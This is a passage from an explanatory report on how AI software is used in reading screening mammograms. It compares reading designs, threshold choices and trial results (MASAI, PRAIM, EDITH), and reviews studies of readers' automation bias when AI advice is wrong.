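# Human control, reading skill and responsibility when AI reads mammograms

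## How screening mammograms are read and what AI adds

Breast screening is the routine X-ray examination of women who have no symptoms of breast cancer. It aims to find cancers early, when treatment works better. Each X-ray image is called a mammogram. A trained reader, usually a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images), examines it and decides whether the woman needs further tests. Screening programmes are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) software that has learned from large collections of past mammograms which patterns tend to mean cancer. The software can assist a reader, replace one, or sort the images before anyone looks at them.

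### From the X-ray to the letter

A standard examination produces four images, two of each breast, with one taken from above and one at an angle from the side. In the NHS programme, two readers examine the images and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, a process called double reading (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*). The readers may be radiologists, breast clinicians or radiographers with advanced training. They do not always work independently. Of the five NHS services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), four let the second reader see the first reader's opinion.

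If the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration (called consensus in some programmes), where a further human review decides whether to recall the woman. Some NHS centres arbitrate only disagreements and recall a woman directly if both readers vote for it, while others arbitrate every case that either reader wants to recall. At the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied, 3.9% of cases went to arbitration under the first rule and 11.3% under the second. In Norway, radiologists score each breast from 1 to 5, and a case goes to a consensus meeting if either radiologist gives a score of 2 or higher.

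In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed about 460,000 women through the German programme, some with AI support and some without. Out of every 1,000 women, about 118 went to a consensus conference and 42 came back for further tests such as ultrasound, extra X-ray views or MRI. Most of those 42 had only more imaging, but ten had a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small sample of tissue for the laboratory, and six had cancer.

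Everyone else gets a letter with a normal result. Eight of the nine NHS services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed used paper worksheets to move a case from one reading step to the next, and staff valued them as a check that the right result went out. Software cannot pass on a paper worksheet, which is one reason adding AI to a programme takes time.

The United States is the main exception to double reading. One reader examines the mammogram there, and that reader's decision stands. Norwegian data give some idea of what a second reader is worth: in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, 23% of the cancers found at screening had caught the attention of only one of the two radiologists. If either radiologist was equally likely to be the one who noticed, a single reader would have missed about half of those, or 11 to 12% of the cancers.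 (A reader who works alone may recall more readily, and so win some of them back at the price of more false alarms.)

### Ten thousand women

The cancers that readers look for are rare. Many European screening programmes find cancer in roughly 6 to 8 of every 1,000 women. England's rate is currently higher. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) gives 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000. Part of the difference is probably because English women wait three years between screens, while Norwegian and German women wait two, so more cancers have time to appear.

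The readers in the study by Warren and colleagues each examined about 6,000 cases a year on average. At 8 cancers per 1,000 cases, each reader would see about one detectable cancer a week. In Norway, the median reading took 25 seconds, according to the screening programme's time logs (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*).

Four measures describe how well a reading process does this job, and all four can be calculated from one small table. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,017,208 Norwegian examinations from 2004 to 2021, all double-read without AI. The figures below are scaled down from that dataset.

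| Of 10,000 women screened | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 59 | 264 | 323 |
| Not recalled | 18 | 9,659 | 9,677 |
| Total | 77 | 9,923 | 10,000 |

The recall rate is the share of all women whom the readers call back: 323 of 10,000, or 3.2%. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the process recalls, here 59 of 77, or about 77%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it leaves alone, 9,659 of 9,923, or 97.3%. The 59 are screen-detected cancers. The other 18 are interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round was due. (A few of those 18 women had in fact come back for tests and been wrongly cleared; the table puts them with the women whom the readers did not recall.)

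Even with a specificity of 97.3%, four out of five recalled women do not have cancer, because the disease is rare. A 2.7% error rate among nearly 10,000 healthy women produces more recalls than a high detection rate among 77 women with cancer.

Sensitivity needs more care than the other measures because it depends on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to be diagnosed. The Norwegian figure includes interval cancers diagnosed within two years. Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round, and found that Google's AI had a sensitivity of 54%. When they counted only the cancers found at the original screen, the same system's sensitivity on the same images was 91%. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without its follow-up period, and figures from different studies often cannot be compared.

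Not every interval cancer is the result of a reading error. *Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2022), a review for the committee that advises UK governments on screening, estimates that programmes miss 15 to 35% of cancers. Some of these misses are errors, but in other cases the cancer was not visible to the reader.

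### What the software takes in and puts out

Mammography AI typically analyzes the same four images and produces a number called the AI score. The Google system calculates this score in three steps. One model uses all four images to predict whether the woman has cancer. Another draws boxes around suspicious regions in each image. A final model combines the two results to score each box, and the highest box score becomes the score for the whole case. If that score exceeds a preset threshold, the software marks the case for recall and displays every box that scored above the threshold. Such marks are called AI prompts. The reader sees the boxes but not their scores, so a region just above the threshold looks the same as one far above it.

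Other products show a number, commonly on a scale of 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, according to *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*. This number is not the probability of cancer. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) ran a system with a 1-to-10 scale on 99,489 Norwegian examinations. About a tenth of the examinations received a 10. That tenth contained 90% of the screen-detected cancers and 45% of the interval cancers, but only 6.7% of the women with a 10 had cancer. Of the 883 cancers in the study, 16 received a 1, the lowest score.

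A product can also use two thresholds. The German system Vara, which Eisemann and colleagues studied, tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the reader's worklist. It shows an alert for the most suspicious examinations only if the reader has judged them normal. The alert marks the suspicious region, and the reader must accept or reject the suggestion. Examinations between the two thresholds get no tag or alert.

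### Moving the threshold

The score comes from the software, but people choose the threshold, and the choice is a trade between missed cancers and false alarms. Hovda and colleagues tried several settings of Vara on their million Norwegian examinations. Scaled to the same 10,000 women, with the same 77 cancers, the results look like this:

| Share of women flagged | Women flagged | Flagged, with cancer | Flagged, no cancer | Cancers not flagged |
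|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | 39 | 61 | 38 |
| Top 2% | 200 | 47 | 153 | 30 |
| Top 3% | 300 | 51 | 249 | 26 |
| Top 10% | 1,000 | 61 | 939 | 16 |

Of the first hundred flags, 39 are for women with cancer. Raising the flagging rate from 3% to 10% adds 700 flags but finds only ten more cancers, or one for every 70 extra flags. No setting eliminates both missed cancers and false alarms, and the software does not determine how many false alarms are acceptable for one more early diagnosis.

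Comparing the 3% row with the human result (323 recalls, 59 cancers) does not show which is better, because a person may still overrule a flag before it leads to a recall. The comparison also favours the readers, because a cancer counts as screen-detected only if they found it. Of the 51 cancers in the 3% row, readers had also found 48, and about three were interval cancers. It is uncertain whether a flag would have led to an earlier diagnosis in those three cases. In the study by Warren and colleagues, Google's AI flagged 27% of women with interval cancers but marked the right spot in only 16%.

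A threshold that suits one clinic may fail in another. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied a single threshold of 23 out of 100 to images from a Swiss programme. The AI flagged 23.5% of women whose images came from a Siemens machine and 5.0% of those whose images came from a Philips machine, although the two groups of women were similar. Of the 16 screen-detected cancers that fell below the threshold, 12 were on Philips images. Separate thresholds for each machine cut the total number of flags by nearly a third, though the AI still missed 8 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on the Philips device. The cancer counts are small, but the gap in flagging rates is far too large to be chance.

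Thresholds can also become unsuitable over time. Kelly and colleagues set thresholds for two London services using 2016 images, then ran the AI on live cases from late 2023 without affecting anyone's care. It marked 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The target was to stay within two percentage points of the first reader's rate. One service met it and the other missed it by a wide margin. Who controls recall in an AI-supported programme therefore depends on who sets the threshold and who checks it after a new X-ray machine arrives.

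### What the AI leaves out

Human readers can usually compare a woman's new mammograms with her earlier ones, and a spot that has not changed in three years is less worrying than a new one. Neither Google's system nor the iCAD product in the Swiss study uses earlier images. In the study by Warren and colleagues, readers who arbitrated AI-read cases with earlier images reported that those images changed their decision 60% of the time. Kelly and colleagues found that at women's first screens, when there are no earlier images to compare, the AI marked 7.1% for recall and the first reader marked 11.8%. At later screens, the AI marked more women than the human readers did, perhaps because it could not use the earlier images.

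An AI score computed from the images alone also leaves out clinical history, such as the previous breast surgery and any family history of breast cancer that women in the Swiss programme report.

AI software cannot process some mammograms. Google's system excludes women with breast implants, examinations with more or fewer than four images, and those that need repeating for technical reasons. These exclusions covered 8.7% of the women in the study by Warren and colleagues. In Switzerland, one screening site had to drop out of the analysis because its X-ray machine was incompatible with the AI for most of the study period. Women in these groups still need two human readers, so a programme that replaces its second reader with AI will still need a human second reader for some women.

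### The shortage of readers

Much of the pressure to adopt AI comes from a shortage of staff. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts that it will reach 40% by 2030. It also projects that 22% of breast radiologists will retire, in line with the rest of the profession. Demand is growing too. England screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25, 10.3% more than the year before, and double reading meant more than four million readings. The evidence for the United States is weaker. Allegretto's *Survey* reported in February 2026 that nearly four in five practices were short of breast imaging radiologists, but the figure comes from Medicus Healthcare Solutions, a staffing company with a commercial interest in reporting shortages.

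How much AI would relieve the shortage is less clear. In the UK census, which covers all of radiology, nearly three-quarters of departments that already use AI to help interpret images report no effect on their workload. In the Norwegian time study, reading screening mammograms took up only 9% of the working time of radiologists at the country's breast centres, because they also examine women with symptoms, run the recall clinics and do biopsies. Hovda and colleagues estimated that replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 person-years annually across Norway. A rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 person-years of work, so a badly chosen threshold could cancel the saving.

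### Three separate questions

Discussions of "keeping a human in the loop" tend to combine three questions. The first is who decides whether to recall a woman: a reader, an arbitration panel or, in effect, whoever set the AI's threshold. The second is whether readers remain able to decide. Human control requires that people have the power to recall and the information, time and skill to use it. A reader who keeps every formal power may still lose some of that skill or rely too heavily on a wrong suggestion (automation bias). The third is who is responsible when a woman whose letter reported a normal result turns out to have cancer. A programme could give the final decision to a reader who has 25 seconds and cannot see the AI's score, and the law could then hold that reader responsible for a miss that the threshold made likely.

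## Who decides on recall in each AI reading design

Screening programmes have found four uses for AI in reading mammograms. It can advise a reader who still decides on recall, or it can replace the second reader. It can also sort mammograms into those that get one reader and those that get two (triage), or report the least suspicious mammograms as normal without anyone looking at them (AI-only clearance).

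Two cancers from a German study help show how the reading design affects which cancers are found. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) gave the mammograms of 15,356 women to two readers and to Transpara, an AI product that scores examinations from 1 to 10. One 65-year-old woman had a triple-negative cancer, a type that tends to grow fast and does not respond to hormone treatment. Only one reader noticed it, and the AI scored her examination 2. Neither reader noticed a 69-year-old woman's slower-growing, hormone-sensitive cancer, but the AI scored her examination 10. Both women were diagnosed because the study sent a case to a consensus conference if either reader or the AI flagged it as suspicious. A design with fewer checks could miss one of these cancers.

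### AI advises a reader

With an advisory system, the same readers as before look at all the images from every mammogram. They can ignore the advice, and the recall decision stays with them or with arbitration. The designer's main choice is when the advice appears.

The largest study of this design is PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, in which 119 radiologists at 12 sites could read with or without the AI system Vara. Vara's "normal" tag is visible before the reader opens the examination. Its alert, called the safety net, appears only after the reader has initially judged the examination normal. A reader who does not use Vara's viewer sees neither the tag nor the alert, even if the other reader uses it. If either reader finds the case suspicious, both meet at least one head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides on recall.

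The readers often overruled the software, both when it flagged an examination as suspicious and when it tagged one as normal. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert. Readers had already judged many of these suspicious, so the alert appeared in only 2,233. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. They also sent 8,032 normal-tagged examinations to consensus, recalled 1,905 of those women and found 20 cancers.

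If a reader rejects an alert, the case is not considered further unless the other reader has raised it. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the 1,156 alerts concerned a real cancer. The advice also affected reading time. The median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for those with no tag or alert, and 99 seconds for those in the safety-net group.

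After statistical adjustment, readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. The rate in the AI group was 17.6% higher, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 5.7% to 30.8%. Readers recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose examination by examination whether to use Vara, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software could enlarge all four images at once. The control group therefore ended up with more of the suspicious examinations. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to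 end up in either group, given the pair of readers and the AI's prediction.

Before the correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000, against 6.0 in the comparison group, and 44.5 recalls against 38.4. Detection was therefore higher in the AI group with or without the correction, but the finding that recalls did not rise depends on it. The team's own checks found no sign of leftover bias, though a randomised trial would not have needed the correction. Some authors worked for the company behind Vara.

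Evidence from the United States, where one reader decides alone and AI advice is the nearest thing to a second opinion, is less encouraging. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports results from Ambinder and colleagues (2026), who compared 21,630 women from 2022 and 2023 with 24,520 women from 2024 and 2025, after radiologists had begun using the AI system Transpara. All had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Detection rose from 6.7 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 and the recall rate from 12.3% to 12.8%, but chance could explain both changes.

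However, the study was too small to rule out a useful gain. A standard calculation from those figures gives a range for the true change from about 1.2 fewer to 1.8 more cancers detected per 1,000 women, and the PRAIM gain of 1.0 is well within that range. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the AI from other changes over the same period.

In the later period, radiologists found 171 cancers, including 15 that the AI missed. The AI rated eight of those 15 examinations low-risk, and in the other seven its marks did not match the cancer. But if the reader in a single-reader clinic dismisses a correct AI prompt, nobody reviews the case. An AI prompt might have given that reader a second chance to find the 69-year-old's cancer. For the 65-year-old, the outcome would have depended on which radiologist was working that day.

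### AI replaces the second reader

In this design, one person and the AI read the mammogram separately, and human arbitrators settle any disagreement. The AI cannot recall a woman by itself, but its reading counts as much as the person's. Either reading can send the case to arbitration, and the arbitrators can overrule both. Warren and colleagues studied this design in London with Google's AI.

Who decides on recall depends largely on which arbitration rule the programme keeps. If a centre skipped arbitration whenever both readers voted for recall, and kept that rule with AI as the second reader, one person's vote would be enough to recall any woman the software had also flagged.

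In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system read the same women's mammograms, so the researchers could compare pairings of readers. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0 to 9%), with 4% fewer recalls, as summarized by Eisemann and colleagues.

In the German study, an average reader working alone found 88 of the 115 cancers, and a second reader brought the total to 105. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that replacing the second reader with the AI would have brought it to about 110. The AI would have found ten cancers that both readers missed and roughly 12 of the 17 that the second reader added, but it would have missed the other four or five. The net gain of about five cancers is small enough to be due to chance.

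The cancers gained and lost also differ in type. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of the slower-growing, hormone-sensitive type, while four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed were triple-negative. The numbers are small, but they suggest that counting cancers alone may make this design look better than it is.

The outcome for the 65-year-old would have depended on which reader the programme kept. If it had kept the one who noticed her cancer, the disagreement with the AI would have gone to arbitration. If it had kept the other, the reader and the AI would have agreed that the mammogram was normal, and the case would have ended there. When the reader and the AI make the same mistake, no other human looks at the mammogram to catch it. The 69-year-old would have had a better chance than under ordinary double reading, because her score of 10 would have forced an arbitration,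 though the arbitrators might not have believed the AI.

Extra arbitration offsets some of the work saved by replacing one reader with AI. In the German study, two readers sent 1,403 cases to the consensus conference. One reader plus AI would have sent 1,848, nearly a third more.

A programme can keep both readers and add the AI as a third, so that it doesn't lose the cancers the second reader finds. Lehnen and colleagues did this, and the ten additional cancers came with 149 additional recalls. Ng and colleagues, whose study Lehnen and colleagues summarise, used a cheaper version in which a single radiologist reviewed the mammograms that only the AI had flagged, and detection rose by 7%. Neither version reduces the number of readings, although many programmes want AI for that purpose.

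### AI triage sets the number of readers

The best evidence for any of the four designs comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of triage. It was the first randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to finish, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Before each session, the 16 radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they could not choose as the German radiologists did.

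According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10 before anyone read it. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one reader, and those scoring 10 went to two. Readers saw the score from the start, in the worklist and on the screen. The software also marked suspicious regions, but only on examinations scoring 8 or above. These marks were hidden at first, and readers were instructed to switch them on only at the end of their own reading.

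Readers saw the score before they started because the designers wanted them to know how likely cancer was, so that they would raise fewer false alarms among low-scoring mammograms and miss fewer cancers among high-scoring ones. Readers could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

The software had its strongest influence at the top of its risk scale, where it labelled about 1% of examinations "extra-high risk". Readers still made the final decision on these. They were instructed to recall the women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

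In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) added the interval cancers from two years of follow-up. The table combines both sets of results.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
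| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which means that it tested whether AI-supported reading is acceptably close to the old method. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading to the rate with the old method was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The true effect could therefore be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI-supported reading reduces them. The upper limit of 18% is just within the accepted margin and would mean about three additional interval cancers per 10,000 women.

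Public accounts have sometimes overstated the interval cancer result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the sounder reading, describing the same 12% drop as non-significant.

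The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but sensitivity goes up when readers find more cancers, even if hardly any fewer appear later. The AI group had 76 more screen-detected cancers than the control group and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the drop would have been about 33. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening round or later, and some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the trial found no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive growths that raise the most worry about needless treatment.

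The number of readings fell by 44.2%, because about 92% of the women in the AI group had only one reader. If that reader overlooks a cancer, there is no second reader or arbitration to catch it. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, 13 of the 115 cancers scored below 10, so roughly one cancer in nine would have had only one reader. The 65-year-old would have been in this group, and her reader would have known about the low score before looking at her mammogram. The 69-year-old scored 10, so two readers would have looked at hers, with the suspicious spot marked.

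Readers in the AI group also had the scores and marks, so the trial cannot separate the effect of triage, which sent fewer mammograms to a second reader, from the effect of giving the first reader more help. All the sites used the same AI product and the same make of X-ray machine. Gommers told AJMC that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI, since at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram.

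### AI-only clearance

AI-only clearance also removes the last reader for the examinations with the lowest scores. Nobody sees these images, so nobody can overrule the software. The people who set the threshold have already made the decision, perhaps months earlier and without any particular woman in mind. Every woman whose cancer scores below the threshold gets a normal letter, and the programme learns of the cancer only when she develops symptoms or comes back for her next screen.

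Skipping human reading of low-scoring mammograms is attractive because they take a lot of work to read and contain very few cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no human had read the examinations in PRAIM that the AI tagged as normal. The reading work would have fallen by 56.7%, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower than in the control group. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the study itself.

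Of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, readers found 20 in examinations tagged "normal", so the apparent loss is very small. However, the calculation counts only cancers that somebody found. Readers could see the tag and spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, and any cancers they overlooked would be missing from both figures.

In the American study by Ambinder and colleagues, Transpara rated 61.3% of the examinations low-risk. Readers recalled 8.5% of the women in this low-risk group, or roughly 1,280, and found eight cancers, six of them invasive. By a similar estimate, if AI alone had cleared these examinations, nearly all of the recalled women would have avoided a false alarm, but eight would have had a cancer missed.

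The types of cancer missed matter as much as the number. If the German programme had cleared every examination with a score of 1 to 7, the band that MASAI treated as low-risk, four of the 115 cancers in the study by Lehnen and colleagues would have gone unread. Three of the four were triple-negative. One of the four was the 65-year-old's, and she would have had no chance of recall, compared with at least an even chance in each of the other designs. Four cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to ask for results by cancer type before accepting an overall miss rate. However, Allegretto notes that a prospective study from March 2026 found that leaving low-risk mammograms out of human reading may be safe and effective.

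### EDITH, the British trial

A UK trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), is now comparing two of these designs with each other and with ordinary double reading. It is planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), describes three arms. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of them, so all the women who attend a centre on a given day have the same kind of reading.

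| Arm | Who reads, and in what order | What sends a case to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Two readers, no AI | Disagreement |
| AI as second reader | One reader, then the AI | Disagreement |
| AI triage | AI first, then one reader if the likelihood of cancer is low and two if it is high | Disagreement, or a very high AI score |

Readers in the triage arm know the AI's result when they look at the images, as readers did in MASAI. A MASAI reader could set aside an "extra-high risk" label as an obvious false alarm, but in EDITH a very high score always goes to arbitration, so a reader cannot dismiss it alone.

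The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) promises women that a human expert will look at all images and that at least two will make the final decisions about cancer detection. Under the rules in the registry, one reader examines a mammogram with a low AI score in the triage arm, and if that reader also thinks it is normal, there is no disagreement to arbitrate. The same is true in the other AI arm when the reader and software agree that nothing is wrong. The promise of two experts therefore seems to cover only recalls and disputed cases. Most women in the AI arms will probably be told their result is normal after one person has looked at their images, which is also how the AI designs save work.

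Women are in the trial unless they opt out, and they do not learn which kind of reading they had. If the AI cannot process a woman's mammograms, for example because she has breast implants, two human readers examine them, whichever trial arm she is in. Each centre also has a short set-up phase, when two readers examine every mammogram and may consider the AI's result.

Recruitment has begun, later than planned. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* originally announced an April start with five AI products, and the registry entry of November 2025 gave 1 May 2026 as the first enrolment date. The University of Cambridge announced on 23 November 2026 that the trial had started in Cambridgeshire, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), from Ghana's New Statesman newspaper,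 gives the number of AI companies as four. By 4 December, The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) had also reported that the NHS was recruiting.

EDITH's organisers will compare each AI arm with standard reading on cancer detection and recall. They regard one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain and up to two additional recalls per 1,000 as tolerable. The main analysis comes at the end of the four-year trial, before full data are available on interval cancers (those that appear between screening rounds), which need more than three years of follow-up. The first results may therefore not show whether AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers, which MASAI also left unresolved.

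The trial has strengths that MASAI lacked. Each centre uses one AI product, also assigned at random, and a later comparison will run the different products on the same mammograms to see which works best with each make of X-ray machine. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

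### Where programmes already use AI

According to Zhang, two human readers remain the standard in the UK outside trials, and the NHS will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective. Besides EDITH, the British evidence will include an evaluation with NHS Grampian in Scotland. *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026), a sponsored article in Times Higher Education, reports that the evaluation found AI could raise cancer detection by 10.4% and potentially cut workload by more than 30%. The AI's developer took part in the evaluation.

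Much of the Norwegian data on AI in mammography comes from running software on stored images. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, for example, applied a commercial product to examinations from 2004 to 2018. Such studies can show what an AI system would have flagged, but not what a reader would have done about it.

A binding national guideline in Germany requires two readers, so the PRAIM sites used AI as an adviser within double reading, and each radiologist could decline it. American clinics can buy the same kind of advice for their single readers, and the practice that Ambinder and colleagues studied has used it since 2024.

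Sweden has gone further, and many of its regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, expects more to follow. She told Lund University that the bar for getting started is rather low, since in principle the software only has to be integrated into existing IT systems. That may be true of installing the software, but setting the threshold that decided in MASAI whether a woman had one reader or two seems harder. Blum and colleagues found that a threshold that suits one make of X-ray machine may not suit another, and MASAI used only one make.

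Denmark's Capital Region introduced AI into its screening programme in 2022, and other Danish regions planned to follow in 2025. Kristensen's *Do we know enough about AI in breast cancer screening?* cites a Danish study in which the reading workload fell by 33.5%. If every mammogram still has at least one reader, about two-thirds now have one instead of two. An official evaluation of the Capital Region's first three years with AI reported about 12 more cancers detected per 10,000 screenings and fewer false alarms.

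The radiologists Kristensen interviewed were broadly optimistic, but they had noticed their role shifting from decision-maker towards quality controller, checking the AI's work. They said that no general guidelines exist for this checking and that nobody had trained them for it. They had learned from experience that surgical scars, implants, blood vessels and lymph nodes can all trigger the software, and that looking at the woman's earlier images often resolves the question.

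## How a wrong AI suggestion changes a reader's decision

In experiments, readers who check an AI's work often don't notice when the AI is wrong, and even screening specialists overlook cancers that it has left unmarked.

### Two routes to error

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, can cause two kinds of error in recall decisions. If the AI marks a harmless spot, the reader may recall a healthy woman. If it leaves a cancer unmarked, the reader may feel reassured, search less carefully and dismiss a faint suspicion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both errors in settings such as aviation, where people act on bad advice from automated systems and overlook problems that the systems fail to flag.

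The second route is harder to guard against. A reader can check a prompt by looking again at one spot, but checking the absence of a prompt means searching four images as if the AI weren't there, and nearly always finding nothing. The same report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its errors when correcting took extra work. In most double-reading programmes, a false prompt also has to get past arbitration before it leads to a recall, whereas if nobody notices a cancer, the woman is sent a letter saying her result is normal.

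Radiologists ran into both problems before modern AI existed, when they used an earlier generation of software called computer-aided detection (CAD) to mark suspicious regions on mammograms. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (Pesapane) recounts that American clinics adopted CAD widely, and insurers paid for it, before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. One comparison cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found lower accuracy with CAD, with an AUC of 0.871 against 0.919. (AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen woman without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Laboratory studies reviewed in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*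 (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) suggest part of the reason: radiologists using CAD were more likely to miss a cancer if CAD had missed it too, and CAD helped with easy cancers but hurt with difficult ones.

### Wrong advice from a sham AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported the first test of automation bias with AI-style advice on mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast looks, which runs from 1 (normal) to 5 (almost certainly cancer). Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the researchers presented as an AI's output. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

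| Radiologists | Correct category when the advice was right | Correct category when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, an inexperienced radiologist graded two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and a very experienced one graded five or six. Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggested grades that were too high.

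Nobody in the experiment read without advice, so these falls do not measure how much accuracy the wrong advice took away. Unaided accuracy presumably lies between the two columns, because right advice raises the first and wrong advice lowers the second. A reader who chooses the wrong category may still make the right recall decision, since categories 4 and 5 both call for a biopsy. The very experienced group had only five members, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

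The main finding has held up in a larger group, though. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms each, again with sham advice. Most of these radiologists were not screening specialists (more than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week). Their accuracy was 78% when the advice was right and 28% when it was wrong. When the suggested category was too low, making the breast seem less suspicious than it looked, 73% of their decisions were also too low. When the category was too high, 58% were too high.

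### Ten screening readers and a real AI

Studies that use sham AI advice show that it can mislead readers, but the researchers choose the errors. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used the real errors of a commercial AI system made by Lunit. They tested people who read mammograms for the NHS programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Ten of them examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same 60 cases with it. The AI marked any region that scored 10 or more out of 100. An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked.

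The researchers had filled the set with AI mistakes:

| Cases | Number | Median reader without AI | Median reader with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | 14 | 71% recalled | 39% recalled |
| Normal mammograms the AI wrongly marked | 14 | 21% cleared | 39% cleared |
| Cancers the AI marked correctly | 26 | not reported | not reported |
| Normal mammograms the AI left unmarked | 6 | not reported | not reported |

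For a group of 14 cancers, a fall from 71% to 39% means that the typical reader found ten without AI and only five or six with it. The readers were experienced and had found most of these cancers six weeks earlier.

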